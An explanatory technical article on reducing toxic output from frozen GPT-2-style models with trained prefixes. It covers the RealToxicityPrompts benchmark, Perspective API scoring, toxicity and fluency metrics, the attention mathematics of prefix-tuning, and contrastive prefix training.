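# Reducing toxic output from frozen language models with trained prefixes

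## Toxic output and the measures used to study it

Language models sometimes produce insults, slurs and threats, even when the user's text is harmless. Researchers call reducing such output detoxification. Some methods train the model further, while others keep its weights fixed, in which case the model is called frozen. One method for frozen models is to train a prefix, a small set of vectors placed before the text's own representations inside the model. Much of the published evidence on prefixes comes from GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is very small by present standards.

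### How a model continues a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program that runs the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to get the next token.

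Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most detoxification experiments also use nucleus, or top-*p*, sampling, in which the program keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs for their probabilities to total at least *p*. If *p* is 0.9, the program keeps the first two tokens, whose probabilities total 0.91, and drops the third. It then draws one of the two, with their probabilities rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27.

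Nothing in this loop checks whether the text is civil. The model's probabilities reflect its training text, some of which is abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over GPT-2's training corpus of about 8 million web documents and estimated that 4.3% of them were toxic. A prompt can lead to abusive text even if every word in it is harmless. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, gives the example "So, I'm starting to think she's full of ...", which has several abusive phrases among its most likely completions. Once the program draws an abusive token, that token becomes part of the context for the next draw and makes further abuse more likely. The same prompt can also yield a polite continuation on one run and a vicious one on the next, so the standard tests sample many continuations of each prompt.

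### What "toxic" means here

Toxicity in this research is narrower than harm. The usual definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that runs the Perspective API, a free service for scoring online comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Insults and bursts of swearing fit this definition, but politely worded lies and calm instructions for building a weapon do not. Toxicity overlaps with hate speech, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that hate speech targets people for protected characteristics, while toxicity covers rudeness to anyone.

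Perspective API takes a short text and the name of a property, such as toxicity, and returns a score between 0 and 1. In the sample request in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, one comment receives 0.9 for toxicity. The service can also return separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content, though most studies of language models keep only the toxicity score.

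The score comes from a classifier that Jigsaw trained on human-labeled comments. Gehman and colleagues used an early version, trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a later multilingual version trained on 38 million records. The score is usually read as the share of readers who would call the text toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), for example, explains a value of 0.6 as six raters in ten calling it toxic. On that reading, a higher score means that more people would object, not that the text is worse, so a common swear word can outscore a veiled threat. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because, in their view, the scores do not correspond to agreement among annotators.

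Most detoxification studies label a continuation toxic if the Perspective API scores it 0.5 or higher. Jigsaw will withdraw the API after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Work on steering language models also needs a word for the property that the researcher wants in the text, and that word is attribute. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, distinguish an aspect, such as sentiment, from the attributes within it, such as positive and negative. In detoxification the attributes are "toxic" and "non-toxic". (Perspective's documentation uses the same word for each of the things it scores, such as insult or threat, which is a slightly different sense.)

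### RealToxicityPrompts

Researchers need a shared set of prompts to compare models or methods. Since 2020 they have mostly used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues published with their paper of that name. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, takes its prompts from this dataset for both untreated and detoxified models.

Gehman and colleagues started from the OpenWebText Corpus, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored sentences from it for toxicity with the Perspective API and took 25,000 from each of four bands: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. They deliberately oversampled toxic text heavily because it is rare in the corpus (about 2% of documents). They then cut every sentence in half. The first half is the prompt for a model to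 continue, and the second half is the human writer's own continuation. The prompts average about twelve tokens. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 99,442 of them in the released file, and roughly 22,000 have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

Half of the sampled sentences came from the two upper toxicity bands, but only about 22% of the prompts are toxic. At least roughly 28,000 non-toxic prompts are therefore the first halves of sentences that score as toxic when taken whole. This means the dataset's "non-toxic prompts" are not a sample of ordinary requests, and a model that has learned to imitate web text may continue many of them with toxic text, as the original writers did.

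A true-or-false field in the dataset marks some prompts as "challenging". Gehman and colleagues looked for prompts from which every model they tried produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. They found 1,225 with only the five original models, and 327 when they included the versions they had tried to detoxify. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), which describes a toolkit for testing models, describes the label as based on the five original models: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL, a model with built-in style controls. Some of the challenging prompts are toxic themselves. Others look innocent but open a quotation, or break off inside a stock phrase such as "full of".

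Qian and colleagues took their test prompts from this subset. Because GPT-2 had already failed on these prompts, its toxicity figures will be higher on them than on everyday text. The subset is therefore useful for detecting a difference between two methods, but poorly suited to estimating how often a user would encounter abuse.

### Toxicity over repeated continuations

Because continuations are sampled randomly, one per prompt gives little information about a model's behavior. Gehman and colleagues therefore sampled 25 per prompt and computed two summary figures, which later studies adopted.

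The first is average maximum toxicity (Gehman and colleagues call it expected maximum toxicity). For each prompt, take the highest toxicity score among its continuations, then average these maxima over all prompts. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the project's website, describes the figure as a "worst-case scenario" for a given number of samples. The second is toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. If $s_{ij}$ is the toxicity score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts with $k$ continuations each, then

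$$\text{average maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k} s_{ij}$$

and toxicity probability is the fraction of the $N$ prompts whose maximum is at least 0.5.

An invented case with two prompts and four continuations each shows the arithmetic:

| | Toxicity scores of the four continuations | Maximum | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
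| Prompt B | 0.05, 0.40, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.40 | No |

Average maximum toxicity is (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55, and toxicity probability is 1/2, or 0.5. The average of all eight scores is only about 0.26, and one continuation in eight is toxic. Both standard measures are pessimistic by design, so a toxicity probability of 0.5 does not mean that half of a model's output is toxic.

Both figures also depend on how many continuations the tester samples. Suppose each continuation of a prompt has a 5% chance of being toxic, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five is toxic is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 25 continuations from the same model, it is about 72%. Stanford AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a page that republishes benchmark scores from five continuations per prompt, notes that they are not directly comparable with the original figures for a similar reason. Two methods can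 be compared safely only when the number of samples and the sampling settings match.

### Fluency and diversity

A program that answered every prompt with "Thank you for your question" would have an excellent toxicity score and no other merit. Studies of detoxification therefore also report whether the text still reads like language, usually by way of perplexity. This is a measure of how improbable a scoring model finds a text. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

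$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to token $t$ after seeing the tokens before it. An equivalent recipe is to multiply the probabilities together, take the $T$-th root, and invert.

If a scoring model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of a text, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers treat lower perplexity as a sign of greater fluency.

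A single unlikely word can raise perplexity considerably. If the third probability in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.125, the perplexity would be 20. This matters for detoxification because a method that steers a model away from the word it was about to produce may lead it to choose one that fits the sentence poorly.

The scoring model is normally larger than the model under test. Qian and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) and scored it with GPT-2 large (774 million). Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, generated text with GPT-2 large and scored it with the larger GPT-2 XL. Perplexities from different scoring models are not on the same scale, so the difference between a 25 in one paper and a 30 in another may be meaningless.

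Dull, repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can score well on perplexity. Niu and colleagues therefore pair perplexity with distinct-*n*, a measure of diversity. It is the number of different *n*-word sequences in the generated text, divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the cat" has five words and four two-word sequences, but "the cat" occurs twice, so only three are different and distinct-2 is 3/5, or 0.6. In "the dog chased a cat", no pair repeats, so distinct-2 is 4/5, or 0.8. Papers usually report distinct-2 and distinct-3. Low values help identify a model whose output has become bland, but a very high value doesn't by itself mean the text is good, since a string of random words would also score well.

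### Ways to detoxify a model

The most direct method is to train the model's weights further on non-toxic text, so that abusive continuations become less probable.

A second approach leaves the language model's weights unchanged and uses a guide model to steer it during generation. PPLM, from *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), uses a small attribute classifier to adjust the language model's internal activations at every step. According to *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024), GeDi trains small language models conditioned on a class such as "toxic" or "non-toxic" and uses the contrast between them to steer the large model. DExperts raises the large model's logits for tokens that are likely under an "expert" model of non-toxic text and lowers them for tokens that are likely under an "anti-expert" model of toxic text.

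The third option is to train a prefix and place it in front of the text's own representations in a frozen model.

The main argument against retraining is that it is expensive. Niu and colleagues note that the largest language models have more than 100 billion parameters, which puts full training out of reach for many people who would like to adjust one. *Plug and Play Language Models* adds that each new attribute requires training the entire model again. Having both a non-toxic version and a cheerful version would therefore mean storing two complete models. A frozen model needs only one copy, and whoever runs it can add or remove the control at will.

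Guide models share that advantage but require extra computation during generation. PPLM is slow because it computes gradients for every token, and GeDi needs a second network of 345 million parameters, as large as the GPT-2 medium model that Qian and colleagues set out to steer. They proposed prefixes to avoid both the gradient computation and the second network.

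## What a prefix is and how it acts on a frozen model

A prefix acts through attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from different positions in the text, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

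### Queries, keys and values

In the attention step, the layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $i$. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}$$

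Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. A token's key determines how much weight it gets, and its value determines what it contributes. If only two tokens are available and their exponentiated scores are 7 and 3, their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, in units called heads.

A prefix adds a few extra positions in front of the text in every layer. Each has a key and a value but no query, because the model never needs an output there. Clive, Cao and Rei (2021), in *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, write the operation for layer $l$ as

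$$K'_l=[P_{l,K};\,K_l],\qquad V'_l=[P_{l,V};\,V_l]$$

where $K_l$ and $V_l$ hold the keys and values of the text, $P_{l,K}$ and $P_{l,V}$ hold those of the prefix, and the semicolon means that one block is stacked on the other. From then on, every token's query meets the prefix keys along with the real ones. Training adjusts the prefix vectors and nothing else.

Li and Liang introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), where they used it to turn data tables into sentences and to summarize news. They started from the observation that context already steers a model. For example, "Obama" becomes much more likely after "Barack". A prefix is context learned through training, and it need not correspond to any words.

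Li and Liang also tried putting the trained vectors between the input table and the model's own text. Results were slightly worse, which they attribute to vectors there being unable to influence how the model processes the input. Because a detoxifying prefix comes before the prompt, it can change how the frozen model represents a provocative prompt as well as what it writes afterwards.

### Soft prompts, text prefixes and adapters

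A text prefix is an ordinary sentence placed before the prompt. Qian and colleagues compared their trained prefixes with the text prefix "This is a non-toxic comment:". The frozen model computes keys and values for those words as it would for any others.

A soft prompt, as in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), replaces the words with trained vectors only at the input layer. The model computes everything above that layer. Any text prefix can be turned into a soft prompt by copying its word vectors, and any soft prompt can be turned into a full prefix by copying the keys and values the model computes from it. Neither conversion works in reverse, so a full prefix has the most freedom of the three. On a dataset of restaurant descriptions, Li and Liang's full prefix reached 69.7 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references, while a ten-vector soft prompt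 reached 62.2.

Adapters are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. They add a vector directly to the model's internal representation, without going through attention. With the same number of trained parameters as the prefix, about 0.1% of the model, adapters scored 66.3 in the same test. Li and Liang also note a practical difference: a server can process requests with different prefixes in one batch, because they all share the same frozen model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, cites an analysis by He et al. that treats prefix-tuning as a kind of adapter, and the formula for attention with a prefix (below) shows why.

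### How large a prefix is, and how it is trained

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every position. One prefix position therefore takes 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. Qian and colleagues used ten positions, which makes 491,520 numbers per prefix. Their detoxification method trains two prefixes, one toxic and one non-toxic, for a total of 983,040 numbers, or about 0.28% of the model's 345 million weights. Their experiment with 14 topics needed 14 prefixes, or about 2% of the model's weights.

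Only one of the two prefixes is needed during generation. Stored as 32-bit numbers, that prefix takes up about 2 megabytes, compared with roughly 1.4 gigabytes for the model.

Training involves many more parameters than the finished prefix contains. Li and Liang found that adjusting the prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values, so they reparametrized it. For the table tasks, they trained a smaller matrix with 512 numbers per position, together with a feed-forward network that expands each row to full size. Even a single-layer network that turned 512 numbers into 49,152 would have about 25 million weights, some fifty times as many parameters as the finished ten-position prefix. After training, they computed the prefix once, saved it, and discarded the network and the small matrix. Qian and colleagues did the same with a large matrix in place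 of the network.

To explain why reparametrizing the prefix with extra parameters helps, Clive and colleagues cite research suggesting that surplus parameters make optimization smoother. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) argues more specifically that reparametrization gives the keys and values a shared structure, and its experiments on vision and language tasks suggest that this structure accounts for much of the benefit.

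A prefix's starting values matter most when training examples are scarce. Li and Liang got better results when they started from the model's activations for real words than when they started from random numbers. Even irrelevant words such as "elephant" helped.

### Attention as a weighted mix

Suppose we add a one-position prefix with an exponentiated score of 2.5 to the two tokens from the earlier example. The total rises from 10 to 12.5. The weights become 7/12.5 = 0.56 and 3/12.5 = 0.24 for the text tokens, and 2.5/12.5 = 0.2 for the prefix. The text tokens lose a fifth of their weight, but the ratio between their weights is still 7 to 3.

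This holds for any prefix. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to the prefix. The output is then

$$o_i^{\text{prefix}}=(1-\alpha_i)\,o_i+\alpha_i\,b_i$$

where $o_i$ is the output the frozen model would have produced without a prefix, and $b_i$ is a weighted average of the prefix's values. To continue the example, let the values be single numbers: 1 and 0 for the two tokens and −1 for the prefix. Without the prefix, the output is 0.7. With it, the output is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.36.

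When the prefix has a single position, $b_i$ is the same vector for any text. The text affects only $\alpha_i$, the strength of the push, which depends on how well the token's query matches the prefix key. The prefix can therefore push hard at one point in a sentence and hardly at all at another, which is useful for intervening only where an insult is likely.

### Whether a prefix can add new abilities

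Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) use this formula in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to argue that a prefix can bring out and combine abilities the model already has, but can't teach it a task that needs a new pattern of attention. Retraining the weights can change which words a head attends to, whereas within the same layer a prefix only scales down all the attention to the text equally and adds a vector.

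They tested this on very small transformers. A one-layer model trained to sort digits in ascending order got 91% of its test sequences right. Full retraining taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a prefix its accuracy on that task stayed at 0%. A second model was trained equally on four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two), and its input didn't indicate which task to perform. Without a prefix, it performed each task about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to 90–98%.

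The same pattern appeared with tasks that a deeper, 40-layer model hadn't been trained on. A ten-position prefix reached 93% on sorting and then adding one, which combines two familiar skills, but only 1% on replacing each number with the number of times it occurs in the list. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain this failure. In a four-layer model, a 12-position prefix reached 0% on the counting task, while LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weight matrices, reached 92% with the same number of trained parameters.

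In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use probability theory to reach a related conclusion. In their account, a model trained on many tasks approximates a Bayesian predictor over those tasks, and a prompt is evidence about which task is under way. A prompt can select a task from the training mix, but no prompt can select certain other targets, and reaching those requires changing the weights.

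This argument still leaves room for detoxification, because GPT-2 can already produce polite continuations. Making them more likely resembles the four-task experiment, in which the prefix only had to select a behavior. The theory would predict that a prefix struggles with insults the frozen model doesn't internally distinguish from harmless text, such as veiled slights, because the prefix would have nothing to act on. That prediction is an inference from the toy experiments, which did not involve toxicity.

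Qian and colleagues write that detoxification requires avoiding certain words depending on the context, and that plain prefix-tuning cannot achieve this. Their contrastive prefixes have the same shape and size as plain ones and act through the same attention formula; only the training losses differ. If contrastive prefixes succeed where plain ones fail, the plain ones were limited by their training rather than by how prefixes act on the model.

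If a prefix only selects among a model's existing abilities, the model can still produce abuse, and anyone who runs it without the prefix gets the original behavior back. Similarly, Petrov and colleagues think the success of adversarial prompts suggests that safety training masks undesirable skills instead of removing them.

### What happens in later layers

The fixed 7:3 ratio applies to one layer at a time. The prefix changes that layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so the next layer computes different queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $\mu$ be the vector that a one-position prefix adds in the first layer, $t_i$ the first layer's output for token $i$ without a prefix, and $H$ the frozen matrix that compares queries with keys in the second layer. Apart from a constant factor, the second layer's score for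 token $i$ attending to token $j$ becomes

$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu+(1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\,t_i^\top H\mu+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third depends on the content of token $j$, so the prefix can raise or lower attention to particular words. In principle, a prefix in the first layer could make the second layer attend less to an insult in the prompt. But it still can't change $H$, which determines how the contents of two tokens interact. Petrov and colleagues therefore regard prefixes as less expressive than retraining even in deep models, though they acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems.

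Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute how much the limit matters in larger models. They trained a prefix for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and plotted the attention weights in its final layer. After they removed the prefix's share and rescaled the rest, the pattern over the text still differed markedly from the original, as one would expect from the two-layer formula. The evidence is thin, with plots for only one example from each of two datasets, but it counts against the idea that a prefix leaves attention patterns intact throughout a deep network.

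### The universality results

A year after their first paper, the same group published a result that seems to contradict it. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that adding a prefix to a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. For sequence-to-sequence functions, a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to sequence length is enough. The paper also bounds the prefix length needed for a given precision.

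The contradiction weakens when the prefix has many positions, because different queries can then match different prefix keys, so the vector $b_i$ is no longer constant. A long prefix can work like a lookup table whose keys mark regions of possible inputs and whose values hold the answer for each region. Hsu and Lai (2026) make this idea explicit in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* by constructing soft prompts that turn attention into kernel regression, a classical method that estimates an answer by averaging stored answers, with more weight on those whose inputs are closer. Their construction works even for a single attention layer with random, untrained weights, but it needs a long prompt, large prompt vectors and a wide network.

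These proofs show that a suitable prompt exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, also construct datasets that a given single layer cannot memorize with a prompt of any length. Petrov and colleagues also examined how trained prefixes use their capacity. Attention was distributed over the prefix positions in nearly the same way across various inputs, so $b_i$ hardly varied. They suspect a conflict between keys and values, because in their formulation one trained vector per position has to supply both. Li and Liang's prefixes, and those of Qian and colleagues, have separate numbers for keys and values, which may lessen the conflict.

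Universality means that no general limit rules out a prefix that suppresses each insult in exactly the contexts where it would appear. It does not guarantee that a prefix of ten positions trained on a few thousand comments will do so. A prefix that small seems more likely to act as a selector that shifts the model toward polite text than as a lookup table.

### Competition between the prefix and the text

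In Li and Liang's tests on GPT-2, prefixes matched full retraining at generating text from tables. On newer models they have done much worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested several training methods using one example per class. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, prefix-tuning reached 5.6% accuracy and LoRA 36.2% at assigning comments one of 28 emotion labels. At sorting encyclopedia abstracts into 14 classes, prefix-tuning reached 61.3% and LoRA 90.1%.

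They blame the softmax. Prefix and text share a total weight of 1, so whatever one gains, the other loses. A prefix that is long relative to the input can drown out the input, while a long input leaves the prefix with little influence. Their alternative, PrefixMemory-Tuning, moves the trained part outside the softmax:

$$o_i^{\text{PMT}}=o_i+\phi(q_i)^\top M$$

Here $M$ is a trained matrix and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function of the query. The text keeps its full weight, and the added term doesn't shrink as the text grows. Across six combinations of model and dataset, this version scored on average 29.4 percentage points higher than prefix-tuning and 8.1 points higher than LoRA.

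The new design removes the shared softmax and replaces the prefix with a more flexible matrix. Either change could account for the gains, so they don't establish that the competition was the cause. More direct evidence on the trade-off comes from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters. The researchers compared its internal representations with and without a prefix, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity fell from 0.88 with 16 prefix positions to 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. With LoRA it was 0.998. Longer prefixes thus disturb the model more, as the formula suggests.

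None of these experiments concerned toxicity, but the trade-off suggests one way that detoxification could harm fluency. A prefix that receives a large share of attention strongly steers the model away from abusive words but also reduces the weight of the prompt that the model is supposed to continue.

### Whether control fades over long texts

If a prefix shares attention with the text, its influence might weaken as the text grows. If we assume for simplicity that every position gets the same score, a ten-position prefix followed by a twelve-token prompt receives 10/22, or about 45%, of the attention at the start. Its share falls to about 24% after 20 generated tokens and about 2% after 500.

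Real attention is far from uniform. Training can give the prefix keys high scores for almost any query, which would slow the decline in the prefix's influence. The text may also preserve some of this influence, since a polite opening makes a polite continuation more likely.

The published evidence doesn't settle whether a prefix's control fades as the text grows. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that long inputs weaken a prefix, but they varied the length of the prefix, not the text. Li and Liang found that the best prefix length was 10 for tables and 200 for summarization, where the inputs were 17 times longer on average. That fits the idea that longer texts need longer prefixes, but the summarization task also used a different model and was arguably harder. Qian and colleagues capped their detoxification outputs at 20 tokens, which is too short to show fading. The claim that control fades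 is therefore an inference from the attention formula. A direct test would generate several hundred tokens per prompt and compare toxicity with and without the prefix in successive stretches of the text.

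## Training prefixes with labelled examples

Qian and colleagues trained detoxification prefixes on the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge dataset, a public collection of comments labeled "toxic" or "non-toxic". Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained their guide model on the same data and say that the toxic label covers profanity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. The simplest way to use such data is to train one prefix on only the non-toxic comments.

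### Learning by imitation

Li and Liang trained their prefixes with the same objective as ordinary retraining. For a comment $x$ of $T$ tokens and a prefix $y$, the language-model loss is

$$L_{LM}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},y)$$

Each term in the loss is large when the frozen model, with the prefix in place, gives the actual next token a low probability. The loss is the sum used to calculate perplexity, before averaging over tokens, so a three-token comment with a perplexity of 4 has a loss of 3 × log 4, or about 4.16. The training program calculates how a small change to each number in the prefix would alter the loss, then shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers it.

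A prefix trained this way on non-toxic comments learns to make such comments more probable, but it learns much less about insults. Suppose one comment contains the words "You are an expert", and that after "You are an" the model gives "idiot" and "editor" a probability of 0.05 each. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p-1$ for the token that actually comes next and $p$ for every other token, where $p$ is that token's probability. The derivative is therefore 0.05 for both "idiot" and "editor", so an update pushes both logits down equally hard. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets the same result by rewriting the loss as a system of rewards. The actual next token earns a positive reward and every other token earns zero, so the other tokens' probabilities fall only because softmax makes the total equal 1.

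Training the prefix to imitate polite comments still makes insults somewhat rarer. Over thousands of comments, "editor" will sometimes be the actual next word and recover its probability, while "idiot" seldom will. But unusual surnames and misspellings also seldom appear, and the loss does not treat abusive words differently from them. The training data also has few examples of the contexts where the prefix is most needed. Polite comments rarely contain the kind of text that leads up to an insult, and many of the challenging prompts in RealToxicityPrompts consist of such text.

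Imitation can even make unwanted text more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter model only on chatbot replies that human raters had preferred to an alternative. The rejected alternatives also became more probable, and some ended up more probable than the replies preferred to them. The model had learned to write chatbot dialogue, which includes both kinds of reply. Toxic and non-toxic comments also have much in common, so a prefix that makes the model write more like an online commenter could make abuse more likely too. This is an inference, since Hong and colleagues adjusted the model's own weights rather than training a prefix.

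### The discriminative loss

Qian and colleagues train the toxic and non-toxic prefixes together and add a second loss, which treats the pair as a classifier. For each comment, the classifier estimates the probability that the text came from the model with one prefix rather than the other. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,p(x\mid y')}$$

Here $p(x\mid y)$ is the probability of the whole comment under prefix $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities. The prior $p(y)$ is the probability of a label before anyone has read the comment. Qian and colleagues assume that both labels are equally likely, so the prior cancels. Write $\bar y$ for the wrong prefix and $\Delta$ for the gap between the two log-probabilities. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(x\mid y)$ gives

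$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x\mid\bar y)$$

The discriminative loss is the negative logarithm of this posterior probability:

$$L_d=-\log p(y\mid x)=\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

Only the gap between the two log-probabilities enters the formula:

| Log-probability under the correct prefix | Under the wrong prefix | Gap | Posterior of the correct prefix | Discriminative loss |
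|---|---|---|---|---|
| −41 | −40 | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| −40 | −40 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| −40 | −41 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| −40 | −45 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The derivative of $L_d$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-p(y\mid x))$. Since $\Delta$ is a difference, the gradient has two parts with opposite signs:

$$\nabla L_d=-\bigl(1-p(y\mid x)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla\log p(x\mid\bar y)\bigr)$$

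Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the comment's probability under the correct prefix and lowers it under the wrong one. The factor in front measures how unsure the classifier still is. It falls from 0.269 at a gap of 1 to 0.0067 at a gap of 5, which makes the update about forty times weaker.

A prefix that helps to classify text may not help to write it. Krause and colleagues, who had earlier combined the same two kinds of loss, tested this on GPT-2 medium with all its weights trainable. The model had to write a sentence that either contradicted a given premise or followed from it, and people judged 300 sentences from each version of the model. With the language-model loss alone, 75.3% of the sentences had the intended relation to the premise. With four different amounts of discriminative loss, the figure was between 79.0% and 81.8%, and ratings of how acceptable the sentences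 were as English hardly changed. The gain was modest and the task was unlike detoxification, but the trained model wrote the sentences directly, which is also how Qian and colleagues use a prefix.

### Two comments in one update

The total loss for a comment is

$$L=0.8\,L_{LM}+0.2\,L_d$$

Qian and colleagues trained the prefixes on batches of eight comments, going through the data five times. The frozen model processes each comment twice, once after each prefix, to produce the two log-probabilities. The program uses these to compute both losses, traces their gradients back through the frozen model to the prefixes, and adds up the results for the batch. The AdamW optimizer then updates both prefixes with a learning rate of 0.00002.

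If we combine the gradients, the push toward a comment under its correct prefix has a strength of 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − posterior), and the push away from it under the wrong prefix has a strength of 0.2 × (1 − posterior). Take two invented comments early in training:

| | "You are an expert" (non-toxic) | "You are an idiot" (toxic) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the non-toxic prefix | −20.0 | −19.5 |
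| Log-probability under the toxic prefix | −20.5 | −20.0 |
| Posterior of the correct prefix | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Push on the non-toxic prefix | 0.876 toward the comment | 0.124 away from it |
| Push on the toxic prefix | 0.076 away from the comment | 0.924 toward it |

The prefixes classify the first comment correctly but with low confidence, and they misclassify the second. The second comment would have no effect on the non-toxic prefix under plain prefix-tuning, but here it trains that prefix to make the insult less likely in the context where it occurs.

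That push acts directly on the toxic word, though it looks weak beside the others. Suppose again that the model with the non-toxic prefix gives "idiot" a probability of 0.05 after "You are an". The toxic comment pushes the logit of "idiot" down with a strength of 0.124 × 0.95, or about 0.118. The language-model loss on "You are an expert" pushes it down with a strength of only 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04, and also pushes down the logit of "editor".

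Training on the toxic comment also lowers the probability of "You", "are" and "an", because the loss applies to the whole comment. Many non-toxic comments contain those words and raise their probability again, but few contain "idiot". Over thousands of updates, the lasting effect should therefore be mostly on the words and contexts that distinguish toxic comments from non-toxic ones. This is why the toxic examples matter even though only the non-toxic prefix is used to generate text afterwards.

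By these formulas, the push away from a comment is never more than a fifth as strong as the push toward it, because the push away cannot exceed 0.2 and the push toward is always 0.8 larger. This limit depends on summing the language-model loss over tokens, as Qian and colleagues do in their formula, whereas Krause and colleagues average theirs. If a program averaged only the language-model loss, that loss's effective weight on a 50-token comment would drop from 0.8 to 0.016, and the discriminative loss would dominate at first.

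### Small preferences over long comments

A gap of 5 in log-probability means that the comment is about 148 times as probable under the correct prefix as under the other. Over 50 tokens, this takes a difference of only 0.1 per token, so each token has to be on average about 10.5% more probable under the correct prefix, for example 0.221 instead of 0.2. At this gap, the posterior is already 0.993 and the loss is close to zero.

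The discriminative loss is the same whether the gap between the two prefixes comes from 50 small differences in probability or from one slur that is 148 times less probable under the non-toxic prefix. In the first case, the prefixes may separate the comments by tone, punctuation or sentence length, and the model may still produce the slur under the non-toxic prefix. A low loss on long comments is therefore weak evidence that the prefix avoids particular words.

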